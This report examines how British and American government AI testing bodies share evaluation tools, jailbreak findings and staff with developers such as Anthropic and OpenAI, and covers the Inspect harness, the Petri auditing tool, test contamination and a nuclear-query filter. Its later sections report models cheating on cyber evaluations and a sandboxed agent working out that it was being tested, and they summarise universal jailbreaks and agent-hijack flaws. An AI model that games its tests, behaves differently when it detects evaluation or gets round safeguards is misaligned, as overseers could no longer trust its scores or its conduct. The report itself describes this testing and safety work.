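# How government AI testing bodies pass methods and staff to private AI developers

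## Government AI testing bodies and what can pass from them to developers

A government AI testing body is a public institution that tests advanced AI models for dangerous abilities and weak safeguards. Private developers such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind build the models and add the safeguards, which are meant to stop a model from helping with harmful requests. Britain has one of the largest testing bodies, the AI Security Institute (AISI), and the United States has a smaller centre in its Commerce Department. Japan, Canada and Singapore are among the other countries that have formed similar institutes. These bodies write software, invent tests, gather findings and train specialists. Much of this is useful to the developers, and some of it reaches them. People disagree about whether the public is better or worse protected as a result.

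Government testing bodies work by running evaluations, which are structured tests of what a model can do or how it behaves. The UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023), the paper that set up AISI, says the aim is to better understand what systems can do, how they behave and how well their safeguards work. AISI's evaluations do not give a pass or a fail, and the paper ruled out certifying any system as safe.

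A recent example is Zero Energy, a simulated company network that the AI Security Institute (AISI) built to find out whether AI models could break into a well-defended target without human help. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (1 December 2026) reports that the two OpenAI models succeeded in every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol never did. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded 12 times out of 12 and GPT-6 Astra 11 out of 11, according to Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*. The median successful run cost $168 with GPT-6.2 Astra and $429 with GPT-6 Astra. AISI had spent five months on the network and had predicted that no model released in 2026 would get through it, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*.

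The result has limits because no human defenders were watching the network, a setup error gave the models a better starting position than AISI had intended, and the models ran without the cyber safeguards that the public versions have. Even so, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre told organisations to revisit their risk assessments. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) names SpecterOps, an American security company, as a partner in building the network. The evaluation therefore involved a developer's cooperation and a private firm's skill, and its published result was available to OpenAI's competitors as well as to OpenAI.

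### The British institute and the American centre

AISI began as the Frontier AI Taskforce, which Rishi Sunak's government announced in April 2023 with an initial £100 million in funding. That November, the government made the Taskforce permanent and renamed it the AI Safety Institute. In February 2025 it became the AI Security Institute, a change it has described as a move to a more focused remit.

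The AI Security Institute is part of a government department, and its founders designed it to behave like a startup. It has £66 million a year, priority use of publicly funded supercomputers and, by its own count, more than 100 technical staff. The New York Times' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* gives a somewhat lower figure of roughly 100 employees in all, and describes them as coming from the intelligence agencies, universities and technology companies. Staff below the senior leaders earn up to £145,000, which is high for a British public body but far less than the multimillion-dollar packages that many of them turned down at AI companies. The institute studied more than 30 advanced systems in its first two years or so, according to its *Frontier AI Trends Report*.

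The Biden administration founded the American centre as the US AI Safety Institute. Under President Donald Trump it became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), and by November 2026 it was the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). Its budget is about $10 million a year, which the Associated Press, in *Staff at the US center for AI safety*, put at roughly one-eighth of what its British counterpart receives. When CAISI announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, it had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on models the public had never seen. It has since stopped publishing its reports, and in August 2026 members of Congress began asking why.

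In April 2024 the two bodies agreed to test models jointly, share research and allow experts to move between them. That December they published a joint evaluation of OpenAI's o1 model, which they had carried out before the model's release.

### Why access depends on consent

Neither body can make a developer hand over a model. AISI's founding paper states that the institute is not a regulator and is not responsible for release decisions, and acknowledges that its research depends on access to the companies' systems. The companies had promised the Prime Minister that they would provide this access, but no statute required them to. The American agreements are also voluntary.

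Until a developer releases a model, the model runs only on computers the developer controls, so outsiders cannot test it without the developer's help. After release, a tester can pay for access like any customer, but gets the version with the safeguards on, which is the wrong one for most purposes. To find out what a model could do for someone who had defeated the safeguards, a tester needs a copy without them, and only the developer can supply one. CAISI has said that developers frequently do. Open-weight models are the exception, because the developer publishes the files for anyone to run. AISI has tested several of these, including the Chinese models GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro.

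It is less clear how much the developers show AISI beyond the model itself. AISI advertises "privileged access" to the companies' approaches to development, but The New York Times reported in May 2026 that AISI's researchers receive no information about how the leading models are trained. Both statements could be true if the access covers safety procedures but not training methods.

Events in the autumn of 2026 showed how quickly consent can become uncertain. In April, AISI had been the only government organisation outside the United States to receive Anthropic's Mythos model for safety testing. ANI's *Build machines that serve us* recounts reports in September that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from the British testers until the US government had tested them. AISI wrote in a letter that month that no organisation outside the United States had access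 to Mythos 5.1. On 12 October the British AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, announced that AISI was testing the latest generation of models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon. The Indian Express's *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says* notes that ministers never confirmed a wider loss of access. Narayan conceded that a country relying on someone else's technology has to be clear-eyed about how long any arrangement will last.

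Parliament may change this. Smith's *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms* (2026) reports that in October 2026 the government tabled a clause to a cyber security bill that would give it broad discretion to inspect AI companies anywhere in the world and test their platforms. A month later, the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) still listed the lack of statutory powers for model access among the gaps in British law. The committee, a cross-party group of MPs, wants a new regulator that could delay or prohibit a model's deployment. The regulator would be separate from AISI, which would continue to supply technical evidence, according to the Society for Computers & Law's *House of Commons Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security Bill*.

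For now, a testing body that cannot compel developers to cooperate has to give them a reason to. It can offer good tools, early warning of a flaw and advice from people who have tested competitors' models. Transfer is therefore probably part of why developers continue to cooperate.

### What can pass to a developer

A test harness, the software that runs an evaluation and records the result, is the easiest thing to hand over because it contains no secrets about any particular test. AISI releases its harness, Inspect, as open-source software, so anyone may copy, use and alter it without asking. The institute has since published other tools in the same way, including one for reading the long records that AI agents leave behind and another that determines when a test has run long enough. A body that releases software openly cannot choose who benefits from it or take it back.

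Test content is the questions, tasks and simulated networks that go into the harness. A question is a useful measure only if the model has not seen it before. If a developer trains a model on the test, or tunes it towards the kind of task it expects, the score rises but becomes less meaningful. Testing bodies therefore keep some tests, known as held-back tests, from the developers whose models will take them. They share other content openly, and in November 2024 AISI published dozens of evaluations for other researchers to use. Content can also pass to a private firm that a testing body hires to help build a test, because the firm's staff learn the content as they work. The terms of the contract then determine what the firm may reuse and whom it may tell. Test content can take months to build and quickly stop being useful, even without a leak. In the case of Zero Energy, five months of work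 went into a test that GPT-6.2 Astra solved at the first attempt, with no suggestion that anyone had leaked it.

Findings and expert knowledge mostly pass under agreements and through joint work. AISI's red team, which plays the attacker, uses prompts to try to get past models' safeguards, then tells the company what worked. The company tries to fix the weaknesses and reports back. Xander Davies, who leads the team, told The New York Times that developers "actually strengthen their system with us." The UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* (2025) also credits AISI with helping companies find and fix weaknesses before their systems are widely used. In the US, CAISI's announcement lists "voluntary product improvements" as one purpose of sharing information. Joint research passes on more than a report of faults does, because each side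 learns how the other works. AISI has announced research partnerships with Google DeepMind and Microsoft, studied the poisoning of training data with Anthropic, and tested the systems that AI companies use to monitor their own models internally. Much of this never becomes public. AISI shares some of its research only with certain government agencies and companies, so a developer may know about weaknesses in AI models that voters and most legislators do not.

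Finally, developers can hire a testing body's staff or take them on secondment, in which an employer lends someone out for a time. The founding paper expected secondments to bring company expertise into the institute, and it thanked the companies that had already offered. Nothing prevents staff from moving from the institute to companies instead, and the difference in pay strongly encourages it.

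People matter separately from the documents they write because they have tacit knowledge, which is skill that written instructions do not fully convey. AI testing seems to involve plenty of it. The founding paper named evaluators' tendency to underestimate what a system can do as a research problem. Someone can follow a published procedure exactly and still get poor results from a powerful model because they don't know how to set up the task, how long to let the model run, or when a failure is the fault of the test. AISI has published a protocol for this kind of work, so some of the skill can evidently be written down, while the rest moves when the people who have it change jobs.

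A testing body still has its harnesses and findings after developers copy or read them, but it loses any tester a developer hires.

### Transfer, privatisation and independence

In all these cases the public body keeps doing its job. This distinguishes transfer from privatisation, in which the state sells the public function or contracts it out to a private organisation. For example, AISI giving its software to a developer is transfer, but it would be privatisation if the government sold AISI, or closed it and paid a company to evaluate models instead. Neither government has privatised its testing body.

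Government testing work can also move to private companies without being sold. The heads of Anthropic and OpenAI have been promoting independent evaluation firms to vet their companies' safety practices. The Associated Press noted that developers can limit what these firms see and can stop using them. In the same article, Logan Koepke of Upturn, a civil rights and technology nonprofit, asked what role would remain for government testing if developers test themselves or hire their own examiners. That question becomes more pressing as public bodies teach private companies more about testing.

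In either case, the concern is the tester's independence, meaning its freedom to choose its tests, reach its findings and publish them without pressure from the tested firm or from politicians. The founding paper promised evaluations "independent of commercial pressures", but political independence has proved just as vulnerable. In October 2026 The Information reported a plan to move three senior officials of the American centre to the White House, according to CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House*. The following month the Associated Press reported, citing two former officials, that staff had been asked to report informally to a White House office. Critics fear that someone there will soften findings to suit the industry. Others think that being closer to the President could bring the centre more prominence and money. Outsiders can't easily tell who is right, because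 the centre no longer publishes its research.

Politics can damage a government testing body's independence even if the body passes nothing to a developer. If its independence declines after a transfer, the transfer may not be the cause.

### Two expectations

One hope is that passing methods and staff to developers will improve their testing. Developers carry out most of the testing of advanced models themselves, and in 2023 the British government complained that their safety research had no common standard of quality. If they adopt a public body's tools and methods, their results should become easier to compare and check. If they learn of a flaw early, they can fix it before the public encounters it. A trained tester who joins a developer may improve its work and is closer to important decisions. On this view, a body of 100 people does more good by improving the companies' own testing than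 by running every test itself. The founding paper made promoting best practice one of the government's tasks.

The opposing expectation is that transfer weakens the testing body. It loses its best people to employers it cannot outbid, and those who remain may hesitate to offend a company they hope to join. Developers who know its methods well can prepare for them. A body that has helped design a safeguard will also have to judge later how good that safeguard is. Sunak argued for creating AISI on the grounds that companies cannot be left to mark their own homework, but a testing body that helped design a safeguard is not in a much better position than the company to judge it.

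The two expectations are compatible, because a single transfer could raise the general standard of testing and also leave the public tester less able to deliver an unwelcome verdict. Evidence for the first would be firms adopting a method and then testing better than they did before. Evidence for the second would be tests the public body could no longer run, findings it toned down or withheld, and specialists it could not replace.

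AISI is only three years old, and only developers and officials have read the reports that contain some of the evidence needed to settle the matter. Older transfers have had longer to show their effects. For example, Britain privatised its building research laboratory and sold much of its defence research, an audit firm hired inspectors from the body that examined its work, and wartime governments gave manufacturers a process for making penicillin.

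## Inspect: a British government testing tool that developers use

Inspect is AISI's test harness, which developers can download for free without signing an agreement or hiring anyone. It works with models from more than 20 providers, and AISI runs many of its own tests of advanced models on it. Since 2024, other organisations have built tools around it. Nonprofits now maintain several of these, and one of the most important came from a developer.

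### How Inspect runs an evaluation

*Inspect*, UK AISI's current documentation, divides an evaluation into a dataset, a solver and a scorer. The dataset is a table of samples, each with an input (the prompt the model receives) and a target (the right answer or guidance for grading). The solver gets an answer from the model. It may send the prompt once and collect the reply, or run the model as an agent that uses tools over many steps. The scorer compares the answer with the target and gives a mark.

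An older edition of the documentation, UK AISI's *Inspect*, has a simple example based on the Sally-Anne test, which measures whether a person can tell that someone else holds a false belief. In one sample, Hannah and Noah enter a patio where there is a sweater in a bucket. Noah leaves, and Hannah moves the sweater to the pantry. The input ends by asking where Hannah will look for the sweater, and the target is "pantry". (Noah, who did not see the move, would look in the bucket.)

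Inspect passes this sample to a solver, which asks the model to reason step by step, collects its answer, and then has the model criticise that answer and try again. The final reply may be several sentences long, and a simple text match could mark a correct answer wrong, so the scorer gives the reply and the target to a language model, which judges whether they agree. Inspect repeats this for every sample, calculates the overall score and logs the prompts, replies and marks. To run the test on another company's model, the tester changes the model's name in the command.

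Tests of hacking also need a sandbox, because the model has to run commands as well as answer questions. Inspect creates this closed-off environment, which keeps the commands from touching the tester's own machine. In a capture-the-flag exercise, the model must find a piece of text, the flag, hidden somewhere on a computer. It runs a command, reads the output and decides what to try next. In the documented example, it may submit three answers and exchange 30 messages before Inspect stops it. The scorer only checks whether the flag appears in the submitted answer, but someone who reads the log can see whether the model solved the puzzle, found a shortcut or failed because a tool was broken.

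### How the tool spread

The British government announced the open release on 10 May 2024, after the technology secretary, Michelle Donelan, cleared it. The UK government's *AI Safety Institute releases new AI safety evaluations platform* (2024) lists AI developers, the companies the institute tests, among the intended users, alongside start-ups, academics and other governments. JJ Allaire, the engineer who led the work at AISI, explained the reasons for the release in *Case study* (2024), an article for the open-source industry body OpenUK. He argued that open code would earn trust because outsiders could check AISI's methods, and would give the institute influence over the standards other testers follow.

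AISI chose the MIT licence for Inspect, which lets people sell the software as long as they keep the copyright notice. Companies don't have to tell AISI when they adopt Inspect, which helps the tool spread but makes its users hard to count.

By November 2024, more than 50 people had contributed to Inspect's code, including some from other government institutes and leading AI companies, according to the AI Security Institute (AISI). By June 2026, there were more than 240 contributors. AISI also published dozens of ready-made tests in November 2024. These were the start of a companion library, Inspect Evals, which now has more than 200 tests covering coding, reasoning, scientific knowledge, hacking and the strength of safeguards. Volunteers and contractors built most of the library by rewriting tests that others had already published, including some of Google DeepMind's, to run on Inspect.

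*Apollo is adopting Inspect* describes how Apollo Research, another testing organisation, retired its own test harness after a three-month trial of Inspect. Apollo expected to lose some control over design, wait longer for new features and spend weeks converting old tests. But Inspect would provide secure sandboxes and other features that would have taken Apollo months to build. It would also make sharing tests easier, as Apollo had found it painful to convert its evaluations into the software its partners used. The quality of AISI's engineers seems to have mattered as much as the code, and they sometimes added a feature the morning after Apollo asked for it. METR, an American nonprofit that measures how long a task AI agents can complete, has built its own cloud platform on top of Inspect and contributes code to it.

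In June 2026 AISI went further and published its Engineering Playbook, a guide to everything else a testing team needs. UK AISI's *Releasing AISI's Engineering Playbook* divides this into five layers:

- Evaluate is the test framework itself, which is Inspect.
- Isolate covers sandboxes, with stronger containment for more dangerous work.
- Connect sits between researchers and the companies whose models they call, so that the organisation can audit the calls and control the cost.
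- Run is the researcher's working platform, including the machine, the data and the computing power.
- Scale uses supercomputers to host the largest open-weight models.

AISI published the Playbook to record some of its tacit knowledge, because teams rarely document this work and each new team has to reinvent it. AISI suggests that organisations could use it to build "their own AISI", and developers are free to do so.

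### What developers do with it

Public evidence that a developer uses Inspect is strongest for Anthropic. AISI's 2024 announcement did not name the companies whose staff had contributed code, and its 2026 post on the Playbook names Apollo and METR as users but no developer. Inspect can run the coding agents of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, but this shows only that testers want to examine those products. Other developers may well use Inspect internally, since the licence lets them do so without disclosing it.

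Anthropic used Inspect to build Petri, a tool that looks for bad behaviour such as deception, flattery and cooperation with harmful requests. Anthropic's *Petri* (2025) explains that Inspect gave the tool a ready-made connection to most companies' models. A researcher writes a short description of a situation (a seed instruction). An auditor model turns this into a realistic scenario, plays the user, and talks to the target model for up to 30 turns. If the target refuses, the auditor can rewind the conversation and try another approach. A judge model then reads the transcript and scores the target on dozens of behaviours. One scenario tests whether a target acting as a financial adviser will resist being changed, after it finds a file saying that an update the next day will make it favour high-risk investments.

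Anthropic first published Petri in October 2025 with 111 seed instructions, which it had tried on 14 models from several companies. It reports using the tool in its alignment assessment of every Claude model since Sonnet 4.5. An important part of the company's safety testing therefore runs on software that the British government paid to create.

AISI has in turn adopted a tool from a developer. It used a pre-release version of Petri when it tested Sonnet 4.5, and later made the tool a major part of its tests of whether models would sabotage AI safety research. AISI therefore tested an Anthropic model partly with a tool that Anthropic had designed. AISI can read all of the code and write its own scenarios, which limits the risk, but the choice of judge model can still affect the result. To reduce bias in its pilot, Anthropic used five models from three companies as both auditors and judges,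 and averaged the scores over all 25 pairings. It also found slight evidence that some judges favour models from their own family. Using a single judge would save money but remove the protection that averaging provides.

### Who controls the tools and who pays for them

In May 2026 Anthropic handed control of Petri's development to Meridian Labs, an AI evaluation nonprofit, so that the tool would be independent of any AI company and its results would seem neutral to everyone in the industry. Allaire, who created Inspect at AISI, is a founder of Meridian. Meridian's *Inspect Petri* now describes the tool as a collaboration between Meridian and AISI's red team, based on Anthropic's original work. Petri has grown to more than 170 seed instructions and 38 scored behaviours.

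This makes the tool more independent of Anthropic, which no longer decides what goes into it even though others use it to judge Anthropic's models. It is less clear how financially independent the tool is, because Anthropic did not say in its announcement how Meridian will pay for the work.

Inspect still formally belongs to the British state. Its download page, UK AISI's *inspect-ai 0.3.224* (2026), lists AISI as the author, and the code is in a UK government account on GitHub, a website where programmers store and share software. Whoever runs that account decides which changes enter the official version. The team was still updating Inspect in 2026, with nine releases in the first 20 days of May.

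AISI now shares the work on Inspect with Meridian. The older documentation credits AISI alone with creating Inspect, while the current edition says that AISI and Meridian developed it. UK AISI's *Inspect Extensions* lists 26 add-ons, including nine from Meridian and five from AISI. Meridian's include Scout, a program for reading the long transcripts that agents produce, and AISI has called it "our" tool. Public money paid for the early development, when Allaire was on AISI's staff, but neither the documentation nor the download page states how AISI and Meridian split the cost today.

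AISI has the code for Inspect and could continue without Meridian, and the licence would let Meridian or anyone else continue without AISI. The people would be harder to replace, because a government team that had to maintain Inspect alone might not have the engineers who know why it works as it does.

Funding for Inspect Evals, the library of ready-made tests, has been less secure. The library began as a joint project of AISI, Canada's Vector Institute and Arcadia Impact, a British nonprofit. AISI had paid Arcadia to maintain it since January 2025, and by that September Arcadia had delivered about £110,000 of work. Arcadia then asked for enough money to expand from the equivalent of 1.5 full-time staff to 3. AISI offered £53,000, including value-added tax, for September to November, which was less than a thousandth of its annual budget. Staffing fell to the equivalent of 1.2 full-time staff.

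Arcadia estimated that it needed at least 68 engineering hours to answer most requests on schedule, and it expected to have fewer than 45. It warned that without more money, fixes and reviews could almost stop. Donors on Manifund, a website for funding small projects, supplied the missing $50,000. Two of them, Marius Hobbhahn and Neel Nanda, thought that a larger funder should take over. Government bodies on both sides of the Atlantic were using the library at the time, yet its upkeep depended on a few individual grants. Inspect has relied on small grants in other ways too. Manifund's *1 month full time contributing software to inspect* describes an independent programmer who was seeking another $10,000 to continue for a month, and whose code was the basis for two of Meridian's packages.

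The people who maintained the tests included engineers with ties to AISI and to Anthropic. Arcadia's new technical lead, Jay Bailey, had been one of AISI's first research engineers. Another engineer, Alexander Putilin, planned to work on the library for four to eight hours a week while contracting for Anthropic.

Arcadia no longer maintains the library. Generality Labs' *inspect-evals 0.30.0* (2026), released on 23 November, lists the maintainer as Generality Labs, a London nonprofit that builds tools for evaluating AI risks. The package still lists AISI as its author but does not indicate whether AISI still pays for maintenance.

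### Why sharing a harness differs from sharing the questions

A developer that downloads Inspect does not learn the questions in AISI's held-back tests. Published questions, however, can end up in a model's training data, which researchers call contamination. This can happen by accident, when a developer collects text from the internet, or on purpose, to raise the model's score.

Suppose a testing body has 200 tasks and a model passes 80 of them, or 40%. The body publishes half of the tasks, chosen at random, and keeps the rest private. The model had passed 40 tasks in each half. The developer then trains the next version on the published tasks. That version passes 90 of the published tasks and still passes 40 of the private ones. The overall score has risen from 40% to 65% (130 out of 200), but the model is no better at tasks it has not seen.

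The inflation depends on how much of the test is public and how much the training helped. If *f* is the published share, *p* the score on published tasks and *h* the score on held-back tasks, then

total score = *f* × *p* + (1 − *f*) × *h*

and the total exceeds the held-back score by *f* × (*p* − *h*). Here this is half of 50 points, or 25. If the body had published everything, the score would have been 90% and there would have been no private half to expose the problem.

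A model that had truly improved might also score 65% overall, so the tester has to report the two halves separately to distinguish improvement from contamination. Chance also produces some difference between the halves. With 100 tasks in each, a 50-point gap has a margin of error of about 11 points either way, so it is clearly real. If training had raised the published score only from 40% to 50%, the 10-point gap would have a margin of about 14 points and could easily be luck. A modest amount of contamination can therefore go unnoticed unless the held-back set is large.

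Holding tests back is difficult. *Developing and Maintaining an Open-Source Repository of AI Evaluations* (Abbas, Waggoner and Olive, 2025) describes lessons from eight months of running Inspect Evals. It calls contamination a persistent challenge and says there was no standard way to use private test sets without risking it. Each group of researchers restricted access differently, which made it difficult for the library's maintainers to obtain results on these tests. They wanted a central, trusted procedure for keeping and using private test sets.

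Closed models pose a further difficulty because they run on the developer's own computers, so the tester has to send each held-back question there to get an answer. The developer then has the question, though not the target, and the tester depends on a promise that nobody will keep the question or train on it.

Jay Bailey, who reviews new tests for the library, suggests that before releasing an evaluation, its creator should ask whether it would be acceptable for the leading AI companies to train on it. Training on a test of careful moral reasoning may be acceptable, because the model might behave better as a result, but training on a test of advanced mathematics may not be, because the score would stop being informative. This rule works less well for tests of dangerous abilities, because training on a published hacking test could spoil the measurement and also teach the model to hack.

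In July 2026 the AI Security Institute added another reason to doubt a score on its own when it reported that it had found models cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations. Unlike contamination, cheating happens during the test, when a model finds a way to score without using the skill being tested. Holding back the test questions does not prevent this. The remedy is to read the logs, which a good harness makes easier.

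AISI also found in April that, despite initial countermeasures, an agent inside one of its sandboxes could identify AISI by name, infer who a human operator was and reconstruct a timeline of some of the institute's research. A model that recognises a test may behave better than it would in ordinary use, so Anthropic gave the third version of Petri a component that runs tests with the instructions and surrounding software a model would have in real use. A common harness could make the problem somewhat worse if models came to recognise its format as a sign of a test, so the claim that a harness reveals nothing is slightly too strong.

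These findings do not measure how much training on public tests has raised the scores of current models. They show that the people who run the tests consider it a current problem and have not agreed on a solution.

### Comparable results and inherited errors

A common harness may reduce costs, as Apollo's experience suggests, and make results easier to compare. Founders Pledge's *Our Frontier AI Grantmaking in the First Half of 2026* (2026) notes that the same model can get different scores on the same test because testers do not record the conditions. Inspect's logs record many of those conditions. The American centre has also adopted a shared format for reporting results, developed by the EvalEval Coalition, a research group.

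But two testers who use the same harness can still get different results. AISI showed in 2026 that agents solve harder tasks when testers allow them more computing power, so a score is hard to interpret unless the limit is reported with it. The wording of the prompt also affects scores. Abbas and her co-authors did not tailor their prompts to each model, and they acknowledged that a standard prompt may suit some models better than others.

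Abbas and colleagues warned that a successful central library could become a single point of failure, that everyone might test the same things and overlook others, and that an error in one test could spread through the whole research community.

In September 2025, Arcadia collected complaints from six employees of AISI and two employees of the American centre, who described tests that crashed, badly set-up tools, and faults that produced a wrong score with no warning. In some cases, nobody had noticed that a model had found a way to earn marks without doing the task. Users did not fully trust the tests, so they repeated the checks themselves, which used up part of the time the library was meant to save.

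The American centre had also based its version of Cybench, a set of hacking exercises, on the copy in Inspect Evals. If that copy had contained a hidden fault, British and American testers could have got the same wrong result. Agreement between two governments is much weaker confirmation when both use the same code. A default setting can spread in the same way. When Inspect uses a model to grade answers, the model under test does the grading unless the tester chooses another, and a tester in a hurry may leave the default in place.

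The maintainers require automatic tests of the scorers and any special tools. They run leading models on part of each evaluation and investigate if the result differs from the original by more than 5%. They also read logs to confirm that a person or a strong model can complete the tasks, because a broken tool can make a capable model look weak.

When a full run costs too much, contributors test a random sample, with a ceiling of $100 or 10 to 20% of the data. If four tasks in a set of 200 are faulty, a random sample of 20 would miss all four about two times in three, and a sample of 40 about two times in five. The comparison with earlier results also has a weakness, because the original code is sometimes faulty and the settings used are often unreported.

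Generality Labs now accepts code changes only from contributors it has approved in advance, and it asks everyone else to report problems by uploading logs that demonstrate them. This should keep out some new errors, but it also leaves fewer people able to fix existing ones.

A private harness would probably have more hidden faults than Inspect, because fewer people would look at it. But if each organisation used its own, the faults would differ, and testers would have a reason to look for them when two results disagreed. For the findings that matter most, two bodies could share Inspect but write their tasks and scorers separately, without showing either to developers, though they would have to pay for much of the work twice.

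## Test findings and restricted knowledge shared under agreements

Anyone can download Inspect, but governments share some knowledge about AI risks with developers privately because publishing it would be dangerous. Attackers could use a list of ways past a model's safeguards, for example, or an official guide to which nuclear facts matter most to a bomb-maker. In the best-documented cases, AISI and the American centre tested safeguards with Anthropic and OpenAI, and the US National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), which oversees the country's nuclear stockpile, helped Anthropic build a filter for questions about nuclear weapons.

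### How the safeguard testing worked

The American centre signed its first agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI in August 2024. NIST, the standards agency that houses it, announced at the time that the centre would give both companies feedback on possible safety improvements, working closely with the British institute. Both companies described the results on 12 September 2025, in Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) and OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI to build more secure AI* (2025).

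Testers with only the public product spend much of their time guessing how its safeguards work, so Anthropic first gave the two bodies pre-release prototypes of its safeguards and versions of its models ranging from unprotected to fully protected. It also shared the design of the safeguards, the weaknesses it already knew about, and its detailed rules on which requests to block. The testers could see the scores from the company's classifiers, which are separate AI systems that label conversations harmful or harmless.

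OpenAI gave AISI similar material, including its internal policy on biological misuse. AISI could read the written reasoning of the models OpenAI uses to monitor conversations. The company also switched off some protections during the tests, including the system that bans suspicious accounts, so that AISI could examine one part at a time. Neither company mentions sharing how it trains its main models. This fits what AISI's researchers told The New York Times, and suggests that the institute's "privileged access" is mostly access to safeguards.

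AISI's work with OpenAI is the clearest example of the full cycle of testing, fixing and retesting. In May 2025 AISI began testing whether universal jailbreaks, which are methods that defeat a model's safeguards across a range of harmful requests, could get past OpenAI's protections against biological misuse. AISI reported what it found, OpenAI strengthened the safeguards, and AISI tested them again. The two teams met about once a week until August. During that time OpenAI released GPT-5 and ChatGPT Agent, which carries out tasks on a computer for its user.

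Testing by the British government's AISI produced more than a dozen detailed reports. OpenAI addressed some by re-engineering the product and others by correcting how it enforced its policies or training its classifiers further. It also began using the jailbreaks AISI had found to test its monitoring system.

The American centre worked on a different problem, the security of ChatGPT Agent itself. After the product's release, the centre's staff found two previously unreported flaws. Under certain conditions, an attacker could have taken control of the computer systems the agent could reach in that session and impersonated the user on websites where the user had logged in. The staff at first thought OpenAI's other protections made the flaws useless to attackers, but after further investigation they produced a demonstration attack that worked about half the time. OpenAI fixed the flaws within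 one business day of hearing about them, but its account does not mention a retest that would show how well the fixes worked.

Anthropic had both bodies test several versions of its Constitutional Classifiers, the filters that protect models such as Claude Opus 4 and 4.1. The testers found weaknesses before and after release. Anthropic patched some individually, but a universal jailbreak led it to restructure its safeguards, because a patch would have stopped only that attack and not others like it. The company and the testers were in touch daily at critical times. The testers kept receiving newer versions, so they could check earlier repairs.

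### What the public learned from it

According to OpenAI, AISI thought the safeguards had become substantially stronger by the end of the collaboration. AISI could still find universal jailbreaks, but only with sophisticated techniques, and its attempts set off many warnings. An ordinary attacker would probably have lost the account before finishing. This is a real improvement if the description is right, but OpenAI does not report how long a successful attack took at the start and at the end. It says three testing campaigns took more than 5,000 hours in total, which measures effort rather than results. Anthropic does not say how many weaknesses were found or how much harder each new version was to defeat.

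The testing bodies disclosed much less than the companies. The UK AI Security Institute's *How we’re working with frontier AI developers to improve model security* is a short statement that refers readers to the two companies for details. NIST did the same, and credited the American centre's research with the "concrete security improvements" the companies had described. The public evidence that the testing worked therefore comes from the companies selling the tested products, and the testing bodies cite it as evidence of their own success.

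The testing bodies had been more open about o1. NIST's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of OpenAI's o1 Model* set out their findings in each area they had tested and linked to a technical report. They have good reason to be more secretive about safeguards, since a full report on a jailbreak would teach people how to use it. But they could safely have published how many serious flaws they found, how long each remained unfixed and how many repairs failed a retest.

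More companies have since joined. In May 2026 Microsoft agreed to work with AISI on ways to test dangerous abilities and the safeguards against them. ITPro's *Microsoft joins competitors in handing over AI models for advanced testing* quotes Microsoft's chief responsible AI officer, Natasha Crampton, promising to apply the lessons directly to how the company designs and tests its systems. According to *CAISI Signs Frontier AI Testing Agreements With 3 Companies* (Edwards, 2026), the American centre renegotiated its earlier agreements that spring. The agreements now support testing in classified settings by experts from several government agencies, which will probably increase the share of findings that only officials and developers see.

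### The nuclear filter

Developers have unusual difficulty blocking dangerous questions about nuclear weapons because the people who know which answers are dangerous are not allowed to tell them. In April 2024 Anthropic and NNSA began assessing whether the company's Claude models could give such answers. NNSA staff spent a year trying to get the models to produce them in a secure environment. Anthropic did not disclose the pilot tests' findings because the subject was so sensitive, according to Axios' *Anthropic, feds test whether AI will share sensitive nuke info* (2024).

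On 21 August 2025 Anthropic announced that the partners had gone on to build a classifier that labels conversations as they happen, much as a spam filter labels email. NNSA used its experience of testing Claude to write a list of risk indicators, which are signs that a conversation may be about developing a weapon rather than nuclear energy, medicine or policy. Officials prepared the list at a classification level that let them share it with Anthropic, whose staff turned it into the classifier. The company could therefore learn what to look for, presumably without learning all the secrets behind the indicators.

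Testing the filter raised a second secrecy problem, because NNSA had classified information to protect and Anthropic did not want to expose its users' conversations. So Anthropic took example prompts from NNSA and generated similar ones, some harmful and some harmless. It made more than 300 of these synthetic prompts, according to FedScoop's *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk*. Anthropic ran them through the filter and sent the results to NNSA, whose staff checked whether the filter had labelled the prompts correctly. The company then adjusted the filter and repeated the process.

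In this test the filter labelled 96.2% of all the prompts correctly. It raised no false alarms and caught 94.8% of the harmful prompts. Axios' *Anthropic, DOE team up to spot dangerous nuclear chats* (2025) reports that it passed the other 5.2% as harmless.

These figures make it possible to estimate what the test contained. All of the errors were missed harmful prompts, which made up 3.8% of the whole set and 5.2% of the harmful part, so

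harmful share of the test = 3.8 ÷ 5.2 ≈ 73%

If there were 300 prompts, about 219 were harmful and 81 harmless, and the filter missed about 11 of the harmful ones. Its perfect record on the 81 harmless prompts is encouraging but does not prove much, because a filter that wrongly flagged 3% of harmless conversations would still have about a one in 12 chance of flagging none of 81.

Small error rates matter because almost everyone who asks about nuclear subjects has an innocent reason. Suppose people have 100,000 conversations with Claude about nuclear subjects and ten of them are harmful. The filter would catch nine or ten of those. If it also flagged 1% of the rest, it would raise about 1,000 false alarms, and roughly one flag in 100 would be correct. The true proportions are not public, but a test in which nearly three-quarters of the prompts are harmful cannot show how a filter performs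 when harmful prompts are rare.

Anthropic tested the filter on a percentage of Claude's real traffic. When nuclear weapons in the Middle East were in the news, the filter raised false alarms about people who were only discussing current events. Anthropic corrected this by adding a second step, in which another system summarises several flagged conversations together. The extra context showed that the conversations about the news were harmless.

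The filter also caught harmful prompts from Anthropic's red team, whose members did not know it was running. This test was fairer than the synthetic one in one respect, because the testers were not writing prompts for the filter. Anthropic has not said how many prompts the team wrote or how many the filter missed. It described the filter as working well in real use but gave no rates, and it does not appear to have published any since. A true detection rate would be hard to obtain, because the company would have to find the harmful conversations that the filter had let through.

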